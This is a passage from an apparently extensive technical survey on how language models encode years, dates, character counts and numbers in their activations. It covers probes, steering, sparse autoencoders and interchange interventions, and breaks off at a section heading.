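Modell and colleagues took a closer look at the same GPT-2 vectors for years. In three dimensions they form an open curve that bends several ways, which a flat projection partly hides. To measure distances on it, the researchers assumed that the cosine similarity of two nearby vectors depends only on the distance *d* between their values, as some function *g*(*d*²) that decreases from 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small *d* this gives

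‖φ(*z*) − φ(*z*′)‖² = 2 − 2*g*(*d*²) ≈ −2*g*′(0) · *d*².

So each short step along the curve has length *d* times a constant, √(−2*g*′(0)). Adding up the steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to the difference between the values, however the curve bends. The straight-line distance between values that are far apart need not be proportional to their difference, because the curve may double back.

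They estimated distance along the curve by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so distances on the scale log(2019 − year) fitted much better than evenly spaced ones, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The logarithmic scales that AlQuabeh and colleagues describe for numbers would instead squeeze later years together, because they use the logarithm of the number itself.

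The researchers adopted the logarithm only after even spacing had failed, and chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. One model and one century are not enough to confirm such a formula. GPT-2 also has a separate token for each of these years, so it could have learned the curve as a hundred individual vectors, which a model that splits years into several tokens could not do.

A curve drawn through a few known points may pass through regions that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues found that describing a time as "very early" on Monday shifted the vector towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved a weekday's vector around the ring at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each of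 the seven days and changed rapidly between them.

Clock times shifted the vectors around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the vector towards the centre of the ring instead of around it to a point between the days.

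*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported smooth changes in behaviour along a similar curve, according to Gupta and colleagues, who found such changes only when they intervened close to the output. There, a vector translates almost directly into token scores. After an early intervention, the remaining layers can still pull the vector towards a particular day.

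These results may not apply to years. There are only seven weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues expect the weekday vectors to be especially likely to behave as separate states, but they leave open whether continuous quantities do the same. For years, it hardly matters what lies between 1986 and 1987, but it would matter if the model responded in steps to gradual changes in its activations. That could be one reason why Karl Popper's stated birth year moved in jumps in Heinzerling and Inui's experiment.

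### Fitting a curve to release dates

Most vectors from real text encode much more than a date, so a curve for years has to be separated from everything else. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* introduced a method for this in May 2026, the Manifold Probe. It assumes that a vector is a sum,

*x* = φ(*z*) + η,

where *z* is the date and η contains everything unrelated to it. The algorithm recovers φ from examples with known dates.

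It begins by looking for a function of the date that a weighted sum of the vector's components can predict. Ridge regression fixes this function in advance as the date itself and fits only the weights *w*. The Manifold Probe fits the function *f* as well, by minimising

Σ (*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *w* · *x*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ₁‖*w*‖² + λ₂ ∫ *f*″(*z*)² d*z*.

The last term penalises functions that wiggle. *f* must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the examples, because otherwise *f* = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. One way to solve the problem is to alternate between two steps. The first holds *f* fixed and finds the weights by ridge regression. The second holds the weights fixed and fits a smooth curve through the predictions to get a new *f*. The algorithm then rescales *f* and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

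It then searches for another function that is uncorrelated with those it already has, and continues until it has as many as the user wants. For each function *f*ₖ it also finds the direction *u*ₖ in which the vectors move, on average, as *f*ₖ increases. The finished curve is

φ(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + … .

The *w*'s thus serve for reading the date and the *u*'s for changing it.

The test used vectors from Llama 2 7B for 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, with half of the works used for fitting. At every layer, the function of the date that the probe predicted best was nearly the date itself. The probe's *R*² on the other half of the works was almost the same as that of ridge regression, so a curve dated them no more accurately than a straight line.

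The method also finds further functions that can be read from the model's vectors. The five best, after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, roughly separate the decades, with *R*² between 0.34 and 0.44. This is evidence of a curve, but the curve may come from facts correlated with the date, such as a song being disco. The method assumes that dates are independent of everything else in the vector, and for songs, films and books they clearly are not.

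A steering experiment tested whether the model uses the curve. It covered 1,400 works that had played no part in the fit, 200 from each decade, in prompts that ask for the release year. For each layer, the study fitted a three-dimensional curve and changed the vector at the last token of the title:

*x*′ = *x* + 100 · φ(target year).

With 70 target years and 32 layers, this made 2,240 interventions per prompt. Success was measured as the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over the 81 years from 1945 to 2025 would score about 6%.

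The interventions had some success at moving the answer to the target year. They worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade the work came out. Their effect fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared from layer 20 on. Success also depended heavily on the target year. Steering towards the 1950s disturbed the model enough to affect whether it answered with a valid year, whereas steering towards later decades barely affected this.

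It is less clear how far these results support the curve. The intervention adds the target's vector without removing the original date. By the formulas above, φ(*z*) is already as large as the average difference between works from year *z* and works in general, so multiplying it by 100 pushes the vector far from the curve. The experiment is evidence that the direction towards each point on the curve carries information about that year, but it doesn't show that a vector moved along the curve behaves like one the model produces itself. The comparison with ridge regression covered only prediction, so without the same steering test for a straight direction, we can't tell how much the bend contributes to changing the answer.

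### Counting characters in a line

The study of character counts goes further by tracing how later parts of the model use the curve. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. This requires the length of the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word.

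A linear probe on the vectors after layer 1 predicts the character count with an *R*² of 0.985. But the average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

The comparison with the line width shows what the extra dimensions are for. An attention head decides how much to draw on an earlier position by taking an inner product between a vector computed from the current position and one computed from the earlier one. The current token holds the count *i*, and the preceding line break holds the width *k*. If both were positions on a straight scale, the inner product would grow with *i* × *k* and would not single out the moment when the line is nearly full. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, with an angle ω for each character. The head can then rotate the count forward by some number of characters *m* before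 comparing it with the width:

score = cos(ω(*i* + *m* − *k*)).

This score is highest when *k* − *i* = *m*, which means that *m* characters are left, whatever the width.

The curves in Haiku are more complicated than circles, but the weights of certain attention heads rotate one curve into near alignment with the other. Several heads do this with different offsets. One of them alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others resolve the ambiguity. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum is enough to determine whether the word fits. On real text, such a sum ranked a true line break above an ordinary position 91% of the time.

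Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve's role by intervening on it. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace at one early layer made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. In a finer test, they used a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters and whose next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count, which moved the vector from one point on the curve to another. They could change whether the model broke the line by doing this in the six dimensions alone, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers.

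The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to disrupt it by changing the prompt. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list code changes. Inserting this marker into the prompt diverted those heads and disrupted the model's line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive came from code.

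The model keeps the count in a few dimensions suited to comparing it with a width, and these need not align with the vectors for tokens such as "forty" or "42". This helps explain why swapping the vectors of number tokens left the line breaks unchanged in the later J-lens experiment.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in openly available models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the researchers fitted linear probes at every layer, then ran PCA on the average vectors from the layer where the probes performed best.

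| Model | Best layer | Probe *R*² | Variance in three dimensions | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) |

The small Pythia model did far better than the largest GPT-2, so size is evidently not decisive. The researchers suspect that the training text matters more, especially how much wrapped text it contains.

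No interventions were run on these models, so it is uncertain whether they count characters the way Haiku does. The plots show smooth curves that turn steadily, but PCA produces an arch from almost any sequence of vectors that changes smoothly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average turn was 1.94° per character, or about 290° over a whole line, which is less than a full circle. A curved plot is therefore weak evidence that a model compares counts by rotation. For Haiku, the evidence comes from the weights of the attention heads.

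### How a sparse autoencoder cuts up a curve

In all of these studies, researchers had to know which quantity to look for, except where a sparse autoencoder supplied the first clue. These autoencoders don't need labels, but they tend to break a curve into pieces. Each feature has a fixed direction *v* and a coefficient that can't be negative. Training rewards a close approximation of the model's activations and penalises or limits the number of coefficients above zero.

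To see what this does to years, take the semicircle from 1900 to 2000 again, and suppose that two of the features point at 1980 and 1990. Then

φ(1987) = 0.30 · *v*(1980) + 0.71 · *v*(1990).

For 1986, the two features have coefficients of 0.41 and 0.61, and only the relative sizes of these coefficients encode the exact year. Either feature by itself responds to many years around 1980 or 1990, so someone who looked it up would probably label it with a decade.

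Dictionary training favors having few features active at once, which encourages features that each cover only part of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for Haiku's character counts, each covering a limited range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two were active at a time, whereas a fixed set of features covering the whole six-dimensional space that the counts occupy would need about six at once. Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

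The pieces may be less tidy in other models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that rebuilding various curves took many more features than the number of dimensions the curves occupy. Many features overlapped, and no small group accounted for a whole curve, a pattern the researchers call dilution.

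In the example using years, most of the autoencoders had features that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, along with others that carried information about the decade. Since Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into 198 and 7, a feature for the last digit may just reflect the final token. No feature stood for 1987 itself. This limits steering, because strengthening one feature pushes the vector towards one region of the scale or away from the curve. Moving to a neighbouring year requires changing several features in the right proportions.

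T-Tech found features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that were most active at particular positions in a line. The published descriptions of them, written by language models, often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and worked out how they differed only by testing them on text with known line widths. They call the extra effort of explaining one curve as many separate features a "complexity tax".

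Researchers may be able to regroup the features afterwards. Engels and colleagues recovered the rings by grouping features that point in similar directions. But features from one scale can point in very different directions. On the semicircle, the features for 1900 and 1950 would be perpendicular and those for 1900 and 2000 opposite, so grouping by direction works only if enough features in between connect them.

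Bhalla and colleagues propose to group features by when they are active. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to the observed combinations:

probability(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

The *h*'s account for how often each feature is active. The *J*'s measure how strongly two features go together after accounting for the influence of all the others. *J* tends to be positive for features that cover the same stretch of a curve and is negative for features that cover different stretches, because these rule each other out. A strong value of either sign therefore suggests that two features belong to the same curve.

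In a comparison with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising model clearly separated the three concepts. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, also did so, but similarity between the features' directions did not. When applied to a whole dictionary of features without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning. It also found a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still consider regrouping features a workaround, because features that respond to several things obscure the pattern.

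The comparison did not include years, which may be a harder case. The method would have to connect features for different decades, which rarely occur together, with features for the last digit, which occur with every decade. If the feature for a final 7 is also active in prices and page numbers, its link to the decades would be even weaker.

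## How the digits of a split number are combined

Some of the features that Bhalla and colleagues found for years in Llama 3.1 responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so the model may represent 1987 partly as a set of digits. It could also represent the year's magnitude, its position on a scale from small to large, since a vector with thousands of dimensions has room for both. The two representations would lead to different errors and would give similar vectors to different pairs of years.

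### What each code predicts

If a model represents 1987 only by its magnitude, noise in the vector should mostly produce nearby years, such as 1985 or 1988. If the model represents the four digits separately, noise can change any one of them, so 1887 and 1937 are plausible errors too.

The digits may lie on circles, with 36° between neighbours and 9 next to 0. A closely related code turns the whole number into an angle that completes a circle every *T* years:

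angle(*y*) = 360° × *y* / *T*.

On circles with periods of 10 and 100, the year 1987 is at 252° and 313.2°. Going from 1987 to 1988 changes the first angle by 36° and the second by only 3.6°, so the short period separates neighbouring years. The long period separates decades, because going from 1987 to 1997 changes the second angle by 36° and leaves the first the same.

Using both periods makes the code much more tolerant of noise. With the period of 100 alone, any error above 1.8° would give the wrong year. With both, the period-10 angle can be off by up to 18° and still give the right last digit. The ten remaining candidates are 36° apart on the period-100 circle, so that angle can also be off by up to 18°. Both angles are the same for 1887 and 1987, so the model needs a longer period or at least a rough magnitude to distinguish them.

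The table shows the cosine similarity between 1987 and other years under the two circular codes, if every circle has equal weight.

| Year | Distance from 1987 | Four digit circles | Periods 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1990 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 1997 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1887 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On a magnitude scale, 1987 is closest to 1988 and furthest from 1887, with 1990 and 1997 in between. Under both circular codes, 1988 and 1997 are equally similar to 1987, and 1990 is the least similar of the four years.

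*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked models to judge how similar pairs of numbers were. In all the models it covered, the judgements were described well by a combination of numerical distance and string edit distance, which is the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one number into the other. We would expect this result if models encoded both a number's value and its digits, but answers to questions are only indirect evidence about the vectors.

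### Errors that are one digit off

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining Llama 3 8B's mistakes in arithmetic. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, and found that most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

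Some of these errors could come from the arithmetic rather than from how the model represents numbers, because a forgotten carry also changes a single digit. In a second task, which avoids this problem, Levy and Geva asked the model for the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If the model were comparing magnitudes, it should have done best on the hundreds, where the gap is widest, but it made the most errors there.

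They then fitted a probe for each digit position. It maps the vector *h* at the number's last token to a point in the plane, using the matrix *P* that minimises

Σ ‖*Ph* − (cos 36°*d*, sin 36°*d*)‖²,

where *d* is the digit. The angle of the point gives the predicted digit. The data were the numbers from 1 to 2,000, with 200 left out of the fit. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers left out in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B.

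Probes that read the same numbers' digits in other bases did much worse. Base 11 also needs at most four digits here, but its probes were only 8% accurate in Llama and 12% in Mistral. Decimal digits therefore have a special role in these vectors. Levy and Geva also tried to read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions, and succeeded less than 1% of the time. This result is less informative because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so it rules out an exact magnitude on one circle but not an approximate one.

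The probes are relevant to years because about half of the numbers tested, those from 1,000 up, have two tokens in Llama 3. A probe can read 1987 from the vector at the final 7 only if that vector also contains information about the 1, 9 and 8. The same applies to nearly all numbers in Mistral, which splits them into single digits. Accuracy was low in the first three layers, as expected if attention takes a few layers to bring the earlier digits to the last position. But Levy and Geva gave the models each number by itself, so the results don't show what happens to 1987 in a sentence about an event.

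Their intervention used only numbers from 0 to 999, which are single tokens in Llama 3. On a circle of ten digits, the opposite point is five digits away, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They flipped one digit at layer 3 while the model completed "375+0=" and checked whether it wrote 325. Depending on the digit, the output was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% when they aimed for a particular number along a straight direction. They had to amplify the flipped component by a factor of 19. The digit circles therefore influence the output to some extent, but other information about the number evidently does too.

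Levy and Geva suggest that representing a number by its digits protects it against noise. If the number were stored as a single value, a 1% error would be enough to turn 120 into 121 and would shift 1987 by about 20 years. The same small error in each digit's angle would leave all the digits intact.

### Periodic codes for counting and adding

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports a simpler use of the last digit. A successor head is an attention head that raises the score of the next item in an ordered list, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "13" after "12". These heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

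For the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that the head receives after the first MLP. A number usually shared its most important feature with other numbers ending in the same digit. A linear probe trained to read the last digit of numbers also worked on other ordered lists, giving the last digit of the item's position for 94 of 102 words and letters. The correct digit for both "February" and "twelve" is 2.

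These features can be added and subtracted. Removing the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head respond as if it had received "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such changes worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for the months. When it was smaller, they often failed. Trying to turn 35 into 33, for example, gave a result ten too high. The head is biased towards numbers greater than its input, and the features for last digits don't account for this. Gould and colleagues conclude that it must use other numerical information. A digit code and some measure of magnitude would explain both results, though only for numbers up to 200, which have their own tokens.

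Other work looks for repetition in the vectors themselves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, describe a method from an earlier paper by Zhou and colleagues (2024). If *e*(*n*) is the initial vector of the token for *n*, the strength of period *T* is the size of

*F*(*T*) = (1/√*N*) Σ *e*(*n*) · exp(−2π*in*/*T*),

where the sum covers all *N* numbers. It is large when the vectors repeat every *T* numbers. According to Fu and colleagues, the earlier paper found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many language models and also studied how models use periodic features for addition.

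Angles are convenient for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. With a period of 10, the numbers 7 and 5 have angles of 252° and 180°. Their sum is 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. A network can calculate the result from products of the coordinates, since

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined addition in general-purpose language models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, summarise their finding as a helix that trigonometric operations can manipulate. A simple helix has the coordinates

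(*n*, cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*)).

The first coordinate is the magnitude, and the other two repeat every *T* numbers. A linear probe could therefore recover the magnitude and a circular probe the last digit, so finding one would not be evidence against the other.

A peak in *F*(*T*) alone does not prove that a model can distinguish the digits. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and an LSTM, an older kind, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at a period of 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit from its vectors no better than by guessing. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, the probe scored 85 on the Transformer's vectors. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

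A count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Therefore, probes and interventions are better evidence for a digit code than peaks alone.

Splitting numbers into several tokens may encourage circular representations. When Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition problems with several tokens per number, the models had to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and they developed circular representations. With single-token numbers, whether these representations developed depended on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues also report that probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, even for numbers with several tokens. But these remainders depend only on the last digit, which is always in the last token, so this result doesn't show that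 a model has combined the tokens.

### Reading the earlier pieces from the last token

Štefánik and colleagues tested more directly whether a model joins the pieces. Their probe gives each number *n* from 0 to 999 the score

score(*n*) = Σₖ *a*ₖ sin(φₖ + ωₖ*n*) · (*w*ₖ · *h*).

Training sets the amplitudes *a*, the starting angles φ, the frequencies ω and the directions *w*. The probe uses the same sine waves for all the numbers, so it can return a number that was missing from its training examples. An ordinary classifier could not, because it would learn separate weights for each of the thousand numbers.

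The researchers used models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, all of which have a token for every number up to 999. They took numbers from real text, such as recipes, medical codes and legal documents, and tested the probes on numbers left out of training. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers. A probe fitted to one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the other middle layers too. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic problems, but probes trained on those problems did much worse on ordinary text. This is a reason for caution about Levy and Geva's results, which came from bare numbers.

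The researchers inserted numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles and used a probe to try to read all the pieces from the vector at the last token. In Llama 1B, the probe recovered the second-to-last piece with 99% accuracy. If this holds for years, the vector at the 7 of 1987 also contains 198. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back, but a four-digit year never splits into that many tokens.

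Štefánik and colleagues compared this with the tuned lens, which recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, and only about half the time, although it recovered some ordinary words from as far as five positions back. The pieces of the number were in the vector, but this vocabulary-based readout missed many of them. This is direct evidence of the general problem with such readouts, in a case where the number's pieces have tokens.

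A vector can contain both pieces of a year without representing the year's value. A model that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1987 into 198 and 7 (198 × 10 + 7), and 19870 into 198 and 70 (198 × 100 + 70). To compute the number's value, the model must multiply the first piece by a power of ten that depends on how many digits the second piece has. The probe reads each piece separately, so its success doesn't show that the model combines them.

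The same kind of probe also works on other ordered lists. Štefánik and colleagues fitted it to all but one day of the week, then tested it on the missing day, and did the same for months. In each of six models, it identified 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months, failing only on Monday and January, the first items in the lists. When they reversed the lists, it failed on Sunday and December instead, so the failures come from how the probe handles zero, the value given to the first item. The probe was less accurate on the words "one" to "ten".

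### When a model has joined the pieces of a date

A full date also has a month and a day, which different formats can order differently. Bhatia and colleagues looked for the layer at which Qwen2.5 models compensate for a date being split into several tokens. They gave each model pairs of dates in different formats and trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to tell whether the two dates were the same. They call the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy the "tokenisation compensation point".

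For dates from 1600 to 2010, the 7B model reached this point 14% of the way through its layers and the 3B model 22% of the way, while two smaller models needed about half their layers. The results were the same for dates after 2025. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models combine the pieces of a split date in relatively earlier layers. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, the three larger models all needed between 57% and 61% of their layers, and the smallest never reached this point.

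They attribute this delay to uneven splitting of the prefix "20", which is hard to reconcile with a tokenizer that gives every digit its own token. A simpler explanation is that dates from such a short period share more digits. Two dates chosen from four centuries usually differ in several digits of the year, so a rough comparison is enough. The probe also detects only whether two dates match, and a model could compare them digit by digit without forming a single vector for either date.

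Bhatia and colleagues also traced the order in which Llama 3 combines the pieces. In "03122025", which the tokenizer splits into 031, 220 and 25, the piece 25 became active first, followed by 220 and 031, all at around layers 26 and 27. They report that the order usually isn't year, month, day, which is the order they assume a human reader would follow. However, they found these pieces with the logit lens, which could not have shown a joined year 2025 even if the model had formed one. They acknowledge that they haven't validated the method for dates.

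The effect of fragmentation on accuracy is also uncertain. The evidence that it lowers accuracy is a correlation of −0.61 across time periods and −0.42 across formats. GPT-4o-mini resolved 70.5% of dates from 2010 to 2025 correctly, compared with 61.7% of dates before 2000 and 58.2% of those after 2025. Tokenization may contribute to these differences, but training data also contains more text about recent years.

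*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by the same group, tested whether accuracy is better predicted by fragmentation or by how well a linear readout recovers calendar values from a model's vectors. It analysed 285,000 answers from 19 models in five languages. Readout quality was a much better predictor than fragmentation in English, German and Chinese, but fragmentation was the better predictor in Arabic and Hausa. One interpretation is that models learn to join split dates in languages with plenty of training text, after which accuracy depends more on how the values are laid out in the vectors.

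This evidence is fairly weak. The study is correlational, includes only two languages with little training text, and uses a linear readout that may be overfitted. The published accuracies for OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B are also identical in all five languages, which suggests an error in the data.

### Digits and magnitude in the same vector

There is also good evidence that models represent a number's magnitude. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used linear probes to read the numbers in addition problems, and changed the models' answers by adding vectors to their activations. Levy and Geva point out that the probes' predictions correlated closely with the true values but were rarely exact.

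*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) is more relevant to split numbers because it includes Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into digits. Linear probes on this model predicted the logarithm of a number with an *R*² above 0.998, whether the number was in decimal or scientific notation. The two notations write the same number with different digits in different places, so the model must have combined the digits into something like a magnitude. The result may depend on the fixed prompts, and a single probe seemed to work less well on numbers from scientific papers.

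Even such a high score allows large errors. If the numbers were spread evenly over 20 doublings, from 1 to about a million, an *R*² of 0.998 would allow a typical error of about 20%, or nearly 400 years for 1987. Such a magnitude code would be enough to distinguish a year from a population, but identifying the exact year would also require a digit code.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate the two codes by measuring distances between the vectors of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Differences in the logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and differences in the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. But the second measure tests only whether the vectors encode how many digits a number has, not which digits they are. Nearly all the numbers above 10 in the set end in 0, so the experiment could hardly have detected a circle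 for the last digit.

Cacioli also shifted vectors along a direction for magnitude while a model compared two quantities. In early layers, this affected the answer 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions. In later layers, where the distances fitted a logarithmic scale best, the ratio was only 1.2. Levy and Geva's digit flips also worked at an early layer. Models probably represent both digits and magnitude in many of the same layers, and use them to different degrees in different tasks. The results don't support a simple division in which early layers hold digits and later ones turn them into a magnitude.

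How far this applies to split years depends on which numbers each study used.

| Study | Numbers | Tokens per number |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues, features in Pythia | 1 to 200 | one |
| Levy and Geva, errors and digit flips | 0 to 999 | one |
| Levy and Geva, probes | 1 to 2,000 | one or two in Llama 3, one per digit in Mistral |
| Fu and colleagues, training on general text | 0 to 999 | one |
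| Štefánik and colleagues, main probes | 0 to 999 | one |
| Štefánik and colleagues, large numbers | 1,000 to 10¹⁸ | two to six |
| Cacioli, distances | 1 to 1,000 | one in Llama 3 (except 1,000), several in Mistral |

The single-token results show that models learn digit codes for numbers such as 198. Only two sets of probes provide evidence that models extend these codes across a token boundary, such as the one between 198 and 7, and neither set was specifically for years. Years could differ from other numbers because models repeatedly see the same few hundred of them, each with its own associations. The turn of the millennium would make a good test because 1999 and 2000 are consecutive but differ in all four digits, whereas 1887 and 1987 are a century apart but differ in only one.

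When a model works out a year for itself, the text contains no pieces for it to join. Štefánik and colleagues examined the results of calculations and could read the product of two numbers from the model's vectors with over 80% accuracy. When the model was about to make a mistake, they also moved the vectors towards the pattern for the right answer. With the best setting for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

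These calculations all had results below 1,000, so the model could write each one as a single token. If the answer is 1987, the model might compute the whole year first and split it into 198 and 7 only when writing. Or it might compute 198, write it, and then compute the 7 from the problem and what it has already written. In the second case, no vector would need to contain the complete year until the model had finished writing it.

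## Whether the model uses the year it encodes

Even if a probe finds both pieces of 1987 in one vector, the later layers may not use them, or may use something correlated with the year instead. We can call the year a variable of the model's computation if changing only the year changes the output in the same way as it would in an algorithm that uses the year. Steering birth years and release dates tests this only partly, because the researchers chose what to add to the vector and how much. An interchange intervention instead copies in part of a vector that the model produced for another text.

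### Copying a value from one text to another

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis written as a small algorithm. For the words "In 1987 there", the algorithm might read the year, compare it with the present and choose the tense of the next verb. We run the model on this text (the base) and on another text (the source), such as "In 2040 there". Then we run the model on the base again, but replace part of one internal vector with the same part of the vector from the source run. If that part holds the year, the model should continue as the algorithm would for 2040, with "will" instead of "was".

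Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the requirement exactly. Write *N* for the network, *A* for the algorithm, *x* for an input and *i* for an intervention. The algorithm describes the network if, for every *x* and *i*,

τ(*N*(*x*; *i*)) = *A*(τ(*x*); τ(*i*)),

where τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the translated intervention on the algorithm. Networks rarely pass this test in every case, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

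The individual components of a vector are often the wrong parts to copy. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy *h*₁ in the hope of copying the first input. Both inputs should then count as true. But *h*₁ rises only from −0.34 to 0.60, which makes the sum 1.54, and the network still answers "false". Each component mixes the two inputs, because the network has rotated them by 20°. If we undo the rotation, copy the first component and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is correct.

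In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by training. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the intervention is

*h*′ = *h*(base) + (*u* · *h*(source) − *u* · *h*(base)) *u*.

This gives the base vector the source's position along *u* and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* unchanged. During training, researchers make this swap for many pairs of texts and adjust *u* so that the model gives more probability to the answer the algorithm predicts. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs.

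A variable may also need several directions. *RAVEL* (2024) describes a version of DAS that learns only the directions to swap, which takes less compute than learning a complete rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that also learns how many directions to use, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's choice of pronouns.

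DAS has an advantage over probes because researchers fit its directions to change the model's output rather than to predict a label. But even a perfect score doesn't establish what the copied part represents. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the two words. Closer examination showed that the subspace held the identities of both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In a network trained on a different task, the subspaces with a perfect score did hold relations that could not be separated into the items they related.

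Swapping can also create vectors unlike any the model produces by itself, which is the subject of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

### From 1732 to a later year

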